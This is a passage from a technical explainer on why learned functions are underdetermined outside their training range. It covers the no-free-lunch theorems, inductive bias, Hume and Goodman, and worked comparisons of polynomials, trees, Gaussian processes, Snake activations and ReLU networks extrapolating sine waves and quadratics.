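# How learned functions behave outside their training range, and what a learner has to assume

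## Why data cannot settle what a function does outside their range

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, or *learner*, fits a function to examples. Each example pairs an input with the correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a morning's air pressure with the amount of rain that fell by evening. The learner looks for a function whose outputs come close to the correct ones. People then use that function on inputs for which nobody has supplied the correct output.

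A *loss* measures how far a function's predicted outputs are from the correct ones. A common choice is the squared difference, averaged over the examples. Training adjusts the function until the loss on the examples is small. When this training loss is zero, the function reproduces every example exactly.

The *training range* is the region of inputs from which the examples come (research papers usually call it the support of the training distribution). Predicting the output for a new input inside that region is *interpolation*, and predicting it for an input outside is *extrapolation*. A weather model extrapolates when it forecasts a storm stronger than any on record. An agent that learns from rewards has a related difficulty, since its past rewards may fit several goals.

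Suppose the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training range runs from 0 to 3, so a prediction at 1.5 is interpolation and a prediction at 4 is extrapolation. The four examples don't require the output at 4 to be 4, though most people would predict that, and so would a learner that fits straight lines.

### Many functions through the same points

The rule y = x has zero training loss on these examples. So does the rule

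y = x + c·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)

for every number c. At each of the four inputs one factor of the product is zero, so the added term vanishes whatever the value of c. At x = 4 the product is 4·3·2·1 = 24, and the rule gives 4 + 24c.

| Value of c | Output at x = 1.5 | Output at x = 4 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 28 | 125 |
| −1/6 | 1.41 | 0 | −15 |

For any output v, setting c = (v−4)/24 gives a rule that fits all four examples perfectly and returns v at x = 4. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where many rules fit the same examples equally well but disagree elsewhere.

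Collecting more examples does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose there are ten, at x = 0, 1, …, 9, all on the line y = x. The rule y = x + c·x(x − 1)…(x − 9) fits them exactly for any c, because the product is zero at every example. At x = 10 the product is 3,628,800, so setting c to 1/3,628,800 moves the prediction there from 10 to 11 and leaves the training loss at zero. The same argument works for a million examples, with a million factors in the product. Measurement error allows even more rules, because a function fitted to noisy data only has to pass near the points.

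### Why interpolation is usually safer

The same construction works between the points. At x = 1.5 the product equals 0.5625, so setting c to about 47 gives a rule that fits all four examples and returns 28 there. Logic alone therefore does not justify interpolation any more than extrapolation. The two differ once one assumes that the function is smooth.

Suppose we know that the function is nowhere steeper than 2, so its output changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in its input. At x = 1.5, there are examples on both sides. The function must lie within 1 of its values at both x = 1 and x = 2, which confines it to the interval from 1 to 2. At x = 4, there are examples on only one side, and the function may lie anywhere from 1 to 5. At x = 13, the interval runs from −17 to 23.

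More data inside the training range reduce the uncertainty there but not outside it. With an example every hundredth of a unit between 0 and 3, the uncertainty halfway between two neighbouring examples shrinks to a hundredth of a unit, while the interval at x = 13 stays as wide as before.

The learner has to assume the limit on steepness, because the four examples also fit arbitrarily steep functions, as the large value of c shows. A stronger assumption can make extrapolation provable. If the function is a polynomial of degree three or less, the four points determine it, and it has to be y = x.

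### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learning method that passes over the rival rules as contrived is making an assumption about the target function. David Wolpert showed this in the 1990s with a group of results now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms by their *off-training-set error*, or error on inputs absent from the examples. Loosely stated, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower error on as many target functions as B does. The result holds for losses such as zero-one loss, which counts one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one.

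A case small enough to count by hand proves the central point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not. Writing 1 for the first alternative and 0 for the second turns each bowl into three bits, from 000 to 111, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Now suppose the learner has seen six kinds, all of them N, and has yet to see 110 and 111. Four of the 256 labellings agree with the six examples. Take a learner that predicts N for the first unseen bowl and T for the second:

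| Labels of 110 and 111 in the remaining labelling | Right answers out of two |
|---|---|
| N, N | 1 |
| N, T | 2 |
| T, N | 0 |
| T, T | 1 |

The average is one right answer out of two. Any other pair of predictions produces the same four scores in a different order, so every learner has the same average. The calculation doesn't use the labels of the six known bowls. The argument extends to any number of unseen inputs. At each one, half of the remaining labellings have T and half have N, so either prediction is right in half of them.

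The choice of loss matters here. Wolpert noted in a working paper that, for squared error, some algorithms are better than others even before any assumption about the target. For example, a learner that always predicts a middling number avoids the largest errors that a learner that always predicts an extreme number can make.

*Cross-validation* is the standard way to choose between learning methods. The practitioner sets aside part of the training data, trains each method on the rest and keeps the one with the lowest error on the part set aside. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a second scientist who keeps the method with the highest error instead. Over all target functions, the second scientist does better as often as the first. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to imagine anyone preferring this procedure, but he argues that the preference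 for ordinary cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has yet written down in mathematical form.

Suppose someone tests the rule y = x from the four-point example on two more examples, at x = 0.5 and x = 2.5, and it passes. Adding the factors (x−0.5) and (x−2.5) to the product gives a family of rival rules that also pass but can take any value at x = 4. A held-out test drawn from the training range therefore cannot rule out such rivals.

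### What the theorem assumes

The averages above give all 256 labellings the same probability, which is equivalent to labelling each kind of bowl by tossing a fair coin. Six tosses carry no information about the seventh, so no learner can do better than guess. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore treat the equal weighting as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

Learning becomes possible if the learner assumes that at most one of the three features affects the taste. Only eight of the 256 labellings fit this assumption: two in which every bowl has the same label, and two for each feature. The six examples rule out all but one of the eight, so the learner can confidently predict N for both unseen bowls. That confidence is misplaced if the assumption is false. The rule "hot, bright oatmeal is tasty", which uses two features, also fits the six examples, and under it both predictions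 are wrong.

Wolpert describes the theorem's uniform distribution over functions as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim that all functions are equally likely in the real world. He still holds that anyone who favours an algorithm lacks a formal justification until they argue for a distribution of problems that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this burden of justification is misplaced, because they see no good reason to suppose that the universe generates learning problems by chance from any distribution, let alone a uniform one.

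They retain the weaker claim that for any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another learner performs well. This claim does not depend on averaging over functions, and it is enough for the problem of extrapolation.

The weaker claim is also compatible with the many guarantees in learning theory that a good fit to enough examples leads to low error. The standard guarantees apply to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that they hold relative to a chosen class of functions. If the distribution produces only inputs between 0 and 3, these guarantees do not cover x = 4.

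### Inductive bias

Because more than one rule fits the examples, a learner needs some other way to choose between them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this *bias* in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. It is now usually called *inductive bias*, and the term does not imply a fault. A learner without any inductive bias could only repeat its examples.

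The bias can be an explicit restriction, such as considering only straight lines, or a by-product of the method. For example, a learner that copies the output of the nearest training example fits the four points as perfectly as a straight line does, but it returns 3 at both x = 4 and x = 1,000. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend thinking of many standard methods as procedures with two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning the class of functions under consideration. "Fit the best straight line" is one such procedure. It provably does its job well relative to straight lines, but whether they suit the problem is a separate question.

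Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for simplicity as a universal bias. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, their classification algorithm performs well on all structured problems, meaning those whose pattern has a short description. A preference for simplicity is appealing in the four-point case because y = x is much shorter to write than its rivals. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type assume a particular distribution over problems and then find, unsurprisingly, that some algorithms suit it better. Both positions can be right, because a preference for simplicity may work well in the actual world and still be an assumption about it.

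### The same argument in philosophy

Hume raised this problem in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), where he asked why bread that nourished him yesterday should lead him to expect the same of a similar loaf tomorrow. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs his answer as a dilemma about the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change", and experience cannot either, because every argument from past experience to future cases already relies on it.

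Both halves of Hume's argument apply to a learner. The polynomial construction illustrates the first, since rules that give different values at x = 4 are all free of contradiction. The second applies to anyone who trusts a learner at x = 4 because it extrapolated well before. Its past successes are more examples, and relying on them in a new case is another extrapolation. Hume attributed people's expectation that bread will nourish them to custom, or habit, which explains the expectation without being an argument for it.

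In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added that even if observed cases are a guide to unobserved ones, it is still unclear which pattern to carry forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his example, which uses some future time t. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" therefore has exactly the same form as the evidence for "all emeralds are grue". Yet for an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

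Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in its definition by arguing that this depends on which words are taken as basic. If the basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), then the definitions of "green" and "blue" need a date. The same can be done with the four points by defining a new quantity z = y − x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3). At the four inputs z equals y, so the table of examples does not change. But in terms of z, the rule that gave 28 at x = 4 is the straight line z = x, and the old straight line becomes the complicated formula. A preference for straight lines or short formulas therefore assumes a choice of quantities in which to write them. Goodman himself favoured the word with the longer record of use in past predictions, which he called the better *entrenched* one. This describes what people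 do, but it gets little further than Hume in justifying it.

### A loaded spring

Some extrapolations can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume had merged the true claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, the uniformity of nature. The second claim does not follow from the first. In practice, people rely on specific assumptions about the subject at hand, and they may have good grounds for them.

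Suppose the four examples came from a steel spring, with the load in newtons as the input and the extension in centimetres as the output. By Hooke's law, a spring's extension is proportional to the load up to the *elastic limit*, beyond which the metal deforms permanently. If this spring's elastic limit is 10 newtons, a straight line is the right choice at 4 newtons and the prediction of 4 centimetres is well founded, but the law does not justify using the line at 13 newtons. The law and the limit come from earlier work on springs and steel, not from the four measurements.

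Now suppose the same numbers came from a counter that advances by one at each step and returns to zero after 3. The correct output at x = 4 is then 0. The polynomial with c = −1/6 also gives 0 there, but at x = 5 it gives −15, while the counter shows 1. Someone who knows which device produced the table can extrapolate from it, but a learner that receives only the numbers cannot tell the devices apart.

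A learner given measurements from many springs, some of them overloaded, along with each spring's elastic limit, could learn where extension stops being proportional to load. Hooke's law also rests on observations of other springs, and we extend them to this one by assuming that it is made of similar metal. Sober acknowledged that such a chain of assumptions has no obvious end. But each assumption is more specific than the uniformity of nature, and an engineer who doubts one can load a spare spring of the same make until it fails.

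## A sine wave learned by several methods

The function sin(x) moves between −1 and 1 and repeats every 2π. Suppose a learner sees it only from −π to π, which is exactly one cycle, so the examples contain no direct evidence that the wave repeats. The learner then has to predict sin(x) at 2π and 3π, where the correct value is 0. Some methods return 0 at both points for reasons unrelated to the wave, so the table also includes 5π/2, where the sine is 1.

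| Method | At 2π | At 5π/2 | At 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sine itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree-9 Taylor polynomial | 11.9 | 124 | 796 |
| Nearest neighbour, with an example at π | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Tanh network | approaching a constant | approaching a constant | approaching a constant |
| Linear fit to sin x and cos x | 0 | 1 | 0 |

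### The polynomial

The *Taylor polynomial* of a function copies its value and its first few derivatives at one point. For the sine at zero, the version of degree 9 is

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the polynomial differs from the sine by at most 0.007. The first term it omits from the sine's infinite series is −x¹¹/39916800, which has a size of about 0.007 at π. Tripling x multiplies that term by 3¹¹, or 177,147, so its size at 3π is about 1,306. In the full series, later terms partly cancel it, but the polynomial has none of them, and its last term, x⁹/362880, dominates as x grows.

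Unlike the rival rules for the four points in the previous section, which were built to give different predictions, this one is a short, smooth textbook formula that a pocket calculator could use for the sine near zero. A preference for smooth or simple functions does not obviously exclude it.

### Trees and nearest neighbours

A *regression tree* splits the inputs into intervals, called leaves, and predicts the average of the training outputs in each:

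prediction at x = average of yᵢ over the examples whose xᵢ lies in the same leaf as x.

The last leaf has no right-hand edge, so every input beyond π falls into it and gets the same answer. If that leaf contains closely spaced examples from 3 to π, the answer is about 0.07 at 2π, at 3π and at a million. A nearest-neighbour method always uses the example at or near π for these inputs. Both methods look accurate at 2π and 3π only because the training range ends where the sine is 0. Had it ended at π/2, nearest neighbour would have returned 1 at all three points in the table.

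Boston University's course page *Decision Tree and Random Forest Regression* describes a tree that predicts the daily high temperature from the number of the month. Its last leaf covers October, November and December and predicts their average, 48°F. For next February, entered as month 14, the tree also returns 48°F, although the February in its data was 38°F.

Holding the last value can also be useful because it prevents absurd extrapolations such as a negative age or six stars out of five, as Olivier (2018) pointed out in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a post to the mailing list of the software library scikit-learn.

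### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Before seeing data, the user chooses a prior mean, usually zero, and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²),

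where ℓ is the *length scale*. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains its effect: a small ℓ produces functions that change quickly, and a large ℓ produces smoother ones. With ℓ = 1, the kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.011 at distance 3.

With a prior mean of zero, the prediction after seeing examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs:

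m(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

Here K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, y is the list of observed outputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The point 2π is π away from the nearest training input, and the kernel at that distance is 0.007. The point 3π is 2π away from the nearest training input, and the kernel is less than three billionths. With 128 evenly spaced examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the weights are far too small to offset such a small kernel value, and the prediction at 3π is within 0.0001 of zero. With less noise, the weights can be larger, and the data affect predictions slightly farther away. As a rule of thumb, *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (2020) puts the limit of this effect at one length scale beyond the observations.

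The method also states its uncertainty, as the variance

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Far from the data that list is nearly all zeros, so the variance returns to its prior value, which is 1 here. The 95% interval at 3π then runs from about −2 to 2 and contains the sine. This is more informative than a tree's bare answer. But the observed outputs yᵢ do not appear in the formula for v(x), and *Gaussian Process Regression Networks* (2011) notes that it depends only on how far x lies from the training inputs. If the Taylor polynomial had produced the examples, the interval would be the same, and the correct value of 796 would lie far outside it. The width of the interval comes from the kernel, which the user chose before seeing any output.

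A different kernel gives a different continuation. The periodic kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²),

where p is the period. Two inputs exactly one period apart have a kernel value of 1, as if they were the same input. With p = 2π, the prediction at 2π equals the prediction at 0, the prediction at 3π equals the prediction at π, and the stated uncertainty is as small outside the range as inside it. In the words of *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013), processes with the squared-exponential kernel are "simply smoothing devices". Their only adjustable structure is the length scale, so no quantity of data from one cycle could make them repeat it.

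### Tanh networks

A *neural network* passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed *activation function*, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. With one layer of such units the network computes

f(x) = b + Σ vⱼ tanh(wⱼx + cⱼ),

and training sets the numbers b, vⱼ, wⱼ and cⱼ. As x grows, every tanh approaches 1 or −1, depending on the sign of wⱼ, and the output approaches the constant b + Σ vⱼ sign(wⱼ). How soon it gets there depends on the weights. A unit with wⱼ = 0.1 and cⱼ = 0 has reached only 0.74 at 3π, so the network may still be drifting there. Training chooses the weights to fit the wave between −π and π, and the final level is a by-product.

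Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that the same thing happens at any depth, because once the first layer has levelled off, the later layers receive constant inputs. They also proved that a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, eventually follows a straight line. Neither kind of network can therefore continue a sine wave indefinitely, however well it fits the data.

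### Activations that repeat

An obvious remedy is to use the sine itself as the activation function. Researchers had tried this before 2020 and found such networks hard to train. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates endlessly many separate solutions, and training tends to stop in a poor one. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a compromise that they called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a.

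The Snake function's slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function never decreases. It is a straight line plus a wave, and the constant a sets the wave's frequency. A network with one layer of Snake units therefore computes a straight line plus a sum of waves, where the unit with weight wⱼ contributes a wave of angular frequency 2a|wⱼ|. For the network to continue sin(x) outside the training range, the slopes of the units' straight-line parts have to cancel, and the waves have to combine into one of angular frequency 1.

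Ziyin and colleagues trained a Snake network with a = 10 on a sine wave. It learned the correct frequency both inside and outside the training range, but its amplitude was slightly wrong. They also proved what they call a universal extrapolation theorem, which says that a wide enough Snake network, with the right weights, can approximate any reasonably regular periodic function at every x. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a limited range will find those weights. They recommend setting a between 5 and 50 for data expected to be periodic, and to 0.5 by default for tasks such as classifying images.

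They also applied Snake to the Wilshire 5000, an index of the US stock market, using daily data from 1995 to January 2020. Over the next four months, it had the lowest error of the methods they compared. Its longer-range forecast was a recession from May 2020 to around early 2022, and they attributed this forecast to Snake having learned the long-term economic cycle. But US share prices were back at record highs by August 2020.

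Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested these activations more widely and reported that both Snake and the purely periodic ones "consistently fail at periodic extrapolation". They separated extrapolating when the approximate period is known in advance from the harder task of learning the period as well. In their simplest test of the harder task, a single Snake unit with a = 1 generated the data, and another single Snake unit, starting with a between 0.7 and 1.3, learned from it. Most runs stopped at a nearby wrong value, and only a small minority found 1. In larger networks, training often raised the frequency and used the units as almost straight pieces to join the data points, so the network fit the training range but did not continue the wave beyond it.

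Belcak and Wattenhofer's most successful approach trained a population of small networks, each with its own guess p at the period. Each network received x mod p, the remainder when x is divided by p, and the better guesses became the starting point for the next round. This search needs data in which a wrong period causes errors. Their illustrative experiments used training inputs from −5π to 5π, which cover five full cycles. Inputs from −π to π would cover only one cycle, which any period of 2π or longer fits perfectly.

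### Features that repeat

A simpler approach changes only the network's input. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two versions of a network with five layers of 256 tanh units on 128 noise-free points of the sine between −π and π. One version received x, and the other received two *features* (quantities computed from x), sin x and cos x. They tested both versions on the next full cycle, from π to 3π.

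The experimenters also made a matching set of training data from the Taylor polynomial. Within the training range, the root-mean-square gap between the sine and the polynomial is 0.0016, and from π to 3π it is about 230. The table compares the same predictions with both continuations and gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct function. Two of the methods, TabPFN for tables of data and TimesFM for forecasting time series, are large pretrained models whose weights the experimenters did not change.

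| Examples from | Method and input | Error in range | Beyond it, against the sine | Beyond it, against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Tanh network, x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Sine | Tanh network, sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Sine | TabPFN, x | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| Sine | TabPFN, sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Sine | TimesFM, past values | not given | 8.9% | 99.8% |
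| Polynomial | Tanh network, x | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Polynomial | TimesFM, past values | not given | 9.5% | 99.8% |

On this scale, a method that always answers 0 scores 100%. The plain tanh network does worse than that, with an average error of about 1 on a wave of amplitude 1. Adding the two features makes the same network about 520 times more accurate outside the training range, but no more accurate inside it.

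Since sin(x + 2π) = sin x and cos(x + 2π) = cos x, any function of these two features repeats every 2π, however it is trained. Its output at 3π, for example, must equal its output at π. Every test input has the same features as some input in the training range, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. A linear fit a·sin x + b·cos x is enough to learn the sine wave. Two noise-free examples that are not a multiple of π apart determine that a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the fit exact everywhere.

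The plain tanh network and TimesFM each continued the sine data almost the same way as the polynomial data. TimesFM produced a wave even when the examples came from the polynomial. It had seen only one cycle, so the wave must have come from its pretraining. Here too the continuation depended on an assumption, though nobody had written it down. When TimesFM also received sin x and cos x, its error on the sine fell from 8.9% to 1.0%.

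Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the choice of features and the type of model together determine how the learned function continues outside the training range, while performance inside the range stays essentially the same. Without noise, the gap of 0.0016 between the functions on the examples is visible in principle, but noise soon hides it. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on n examples can guarantee a better chance than Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of identifying the right function, where ε is the root-mean-square gap, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 128 examples and noise of 0.1, that is about 54%, barely better than guessing. A guarantee of 95% would need at least 42,000 examples.

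The success with sin x and cos x is less impressive than the figures suggest, because those features already contain the target function, with the right period. If the features were sin 0.9x and cos 0.9x, they would still take a different pair of values at every point from −π to π, so a flexible network could fit the sine there. But its output would repeat every 6.98 instead of every 6.28, and a perfect fit in the range would give −0.64 at 2π and 0.64 at 3π, where the sine is 0. Aguilar and colleagues ran this test on a periodic function of two inputs. With the frequency 10% too low, the root-mean-square error outside the range rose from 0.008 to 0.258. The error inside it was 0.004, slightly lower than with the correct frequency, so choosing the frequency by its fit inside the range would have selected the wrong one.

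Correct features can also fail when the model is unsuitable. In another of their pairs, x² and 4^(x−1) are close between 1 and 2 but reach 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line, and a linear fit to those logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A tanh network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. Unlike the sine and cosine, which map new inputs back into the training range, the logarithm only brings them closer to it, so the network still has to extrapolate.

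### When the polynomial generated the data

If the features determine how a network continues outside its training range, then sin x and cos x should make its predictions there worse when the polynomial is the true function. They must, because any network that uses only these features repeats every 2π. Such a network, if it fits the polynomial perfectly between −π and π, returns 0 at 2π, where the polynomial is 11.9, and 0.007 at 3π, where the polynomial is 796.

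Aguilar and colleagues confirmed this with SINDy, which fits data with a sum of a few terms chosen from a list. They scored each fit by its squared error relative to the size of the target, so a score near 1 means an error about as large as the target. On data from the polynomial, terms built from sin x and cos x scored 0.000003 inside the training range and 0.998 outside it, while powers of x up to the ninth scored practically zero in both places. On data from the sine, the result was reversed, and the same powers fitted the training range almost perfectly but scored about 37,000 outside it.

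A smaller comparison shows the same pattern. In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), changing the network's architecture cut the mean squared extrapolation error on a sine from 1.172 to 0.082, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh, which levels off. Both tanh errors are small.

Examples from outside the training range can help to choose between candidate functions. Aguilar and colleagues fitted four candidates to noisy sine data between −π and 0: sin x and cos x together, a polynomial of degree 7, a polynomial of degree 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation within that range picked the sine and cosine in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. Testing on data from 0 to π, a range as wide as the training range, picked the sine and cosine every time. Testing on a strip only 0.04 wide picked them in at most 72% of trials, fewer than cross-validation did.

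The wide test worked because polynomials fitted to noisy data on one side of zero are inaccurate on the other. It would not have detected the Taylor polynomial with its coefficients set in advance. Between 0 and π, that polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine, which is less than the experiment's noise of 0.01.

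## ReLU networks on curves, and graph networks on larger graphs

A tanh network trained on the sine wave levels off beyond its data, while a ReLU network ends up on a straight line. Both behaviors follow from the shape of a single unit. In a ReLU network, the positions of the units' bends determine which line the network follows and where that line begins.

### One bend per unit

With one layer of ReLU units, a network computes

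f(x) = b + Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼx + cⱼ).

Each unit is zero on one side of the point x = −cⱼ/wⱼ and a sloping line on the other, so it adds one bend to f. Crossing that point from left to right changes the slope of f by vⱼ|wⱼ|, and f is straight between neighbouring bends.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the training loss, which depends only on the outputs at the training inputs. A unit that is zero at all of these inputs has no effect on the loss, so training leaves its weights unchanged. A unit that is positive at all of them acts as a straight line there, so its bend has no effect on the loss either. A bend outside the range of the training inputs therefore does not lower the loss. The random starting weights may have left a few bends there, but beyond the last one the slope is constant.

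Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² from examples between −3 and 3. It has bends at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and it is exactly right at every integer in the range. One such network is

f(x) = −6 − 5x + 2[max(0, x+2) + max(0, x+1) + max(0, x) + max(0, x−1) + max(0, x−2)],

where the straight part −5x takes two more units, 5·max(0, −x) − 5·max(0, x). Between 2 and 3 the output rises from 4 to 9, so the last slope is 5. Beyond 3 the prediction is 9 + 5(x − 3), which gives 24 at x = 6 and 44 at x = 10. The table compares this network with others that have more bends.

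| Spacing of the bends | Largest error from −3 to 3 | At x = 6 (correct: 36) | At x = 10 (correct: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 26.7 | 50.3 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | 27 | 51 |

Increasing the number of bends tenfold reduces the error inside the range by a factor of 100 but hardly changes the predictions outside it. As the number of bends grows, the predictions beyond x = 3 approach the line 6x − 9, which is the tangent to the curve at x = 3, and the error there approaches (x − 3)².

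More data do not raise the maximum number of bends in a network of fixed size. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks with 12 units on x² over this range. The network used 10 bends with 5 training points and all 12 with 150. The error in the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed. A deeper network can have many more bends than units, but the number is still finite.

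### How soon the line begins

A finite number of bends guarantees a straight line eventually, but the last bend could be a long way from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, a paper published at a conference in 2021, studied what happens closer in. They define the *extrapolation error* of a trained function f on a target g as the average loss

E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))],

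where the inputs x come from some distribution P outside the training range. The definition leaves the choice of P open, and the choice matters. For the tangent line above and squared loss, the extrapolation error is 16.2 if P is uniform from 3 to 6, and 480 if it is uniform from 3 to 10.

Their first theorem concerns two-layer networks, with one layer of ReLU units and an output layer, in the *neural tangent kernel regime*. This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a suitable scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Such a network makes the same predictions as a kernel method. Like the Gaussian process in the previous section, it returns a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs, but its architecture determines the kernel. The kernel of a ReLU network grows roughly in proportion to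 the size of the input, whereas the squared-exponential kernel fades to zero with distance. As a result, the network's weighted sum grows linearly far from the data.

An infinitely wide network has infinitely many bends, so counting them no longer proves that it becomes straight. Theorem 1 instead shows that, for any direction v from the origin, the slope of f along v at the point tv approaches a constant as t grows. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so doubling the distance halves the bound on the difference. The size of the bound depends on the direction and the training data, so the theorem does not give one distance at which every network is nearly straight.

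The theorem's directions start at the origin, where every input is zero, not at the data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, examined a point close to the origin but outside the data and derived quadratic instead of linear extrapolation. Adding a constant to all the inputs can therefore change how the learned function extrapolates.

The theorem does not cover networks of ordinary width, so Xu and colleagues tested them experimentally. They used more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, with networks of two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They moved outwards from the edge of the training range in 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that this line accounts for, and it equals 1 when the predictions lie exactly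 on the line. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they say this held for more than 96% of the results.

An R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of linearity than it sounds, because the measurements extended to ten times the size of the training range. A straight line fitted to x² from 1 to 11 would have an R² of about 0.96. The result still shows that the networks were not continuing a parabola, and certainly not a cosine, for which a straight line accounts for almost none of the variation.

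If the learned function becomes straight along every direction, it can only match targets that do the same. Xu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 examples with inputs no further than 1 from zero, then tested them on inputs as far out as 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. The sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d| has bends, but it is straight along every direction from the origin. The networks extrapolated it correctly only with some combinations of depth, width and learning rate.

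Rocha and colleagues also tested |x| and found that a ReLU network trained on a range containing the bend extrapolates with essentially no error. By their account, extrapolation succeeds only if the network can represent the target exactly and the data include every bend. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth wave with fifty teeth exactly, but data from three of the teeth contain no information about the other forty-seven. The failed runs of Xu and colleagues on absolute values suggest that success also depends on the training settings.

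### Data from every direction

A ReLU network can also fail on a straight line. If the target is y = x and every training input is positive, a single unit, max(0, x), fits all the examples but returns 0 at x = −5.

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a condition that rules this out. The target is a linear function g(x) = β·x of d inputs, and the training range contains a connected region that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube centred there. A two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime then converges to g everywhere as the number of examples grows. By a companion lemma, 2d examples are enough if they are d mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites. For one input, x = 1 and x = −1 are enough. Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by computing the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 such sets of examples, and the errors were zero up to rounding.

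They tested the condition on ordinary networks with up to 32 inputs, training on values within 5 or 10 of zero and testing on values out to 20 or 50. The error was small when the training data covered every direction, and much larger when they held one input at 0.1 or kept some or all inputs positive.

Those two restrictions cause different problems. If an input never varies, no method can learn its effect from the data alone. Positive inputs that vary independently would be enough for an ordinary linear regression, but a ReLU network needs more varied data because it can represent many functions that are straight on one side of zero and bend on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations cause trouble for a similar reason. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, the data include no camels in other settings.

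### Tanh, sigmoid and GELU units

Sigmoid and tanh units both level off at both ends. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that a single-input network of either kind approaches its final constant exponentially fast. Beyond the right-hand edge b of the training range, the network's output differs from that constant by at most Ce^(−κ(x−b)), where C and κ depend on the trained weights. They state in the main text that the convergence occurs at the border of the training range, but they prove it only as x goes to infinity.

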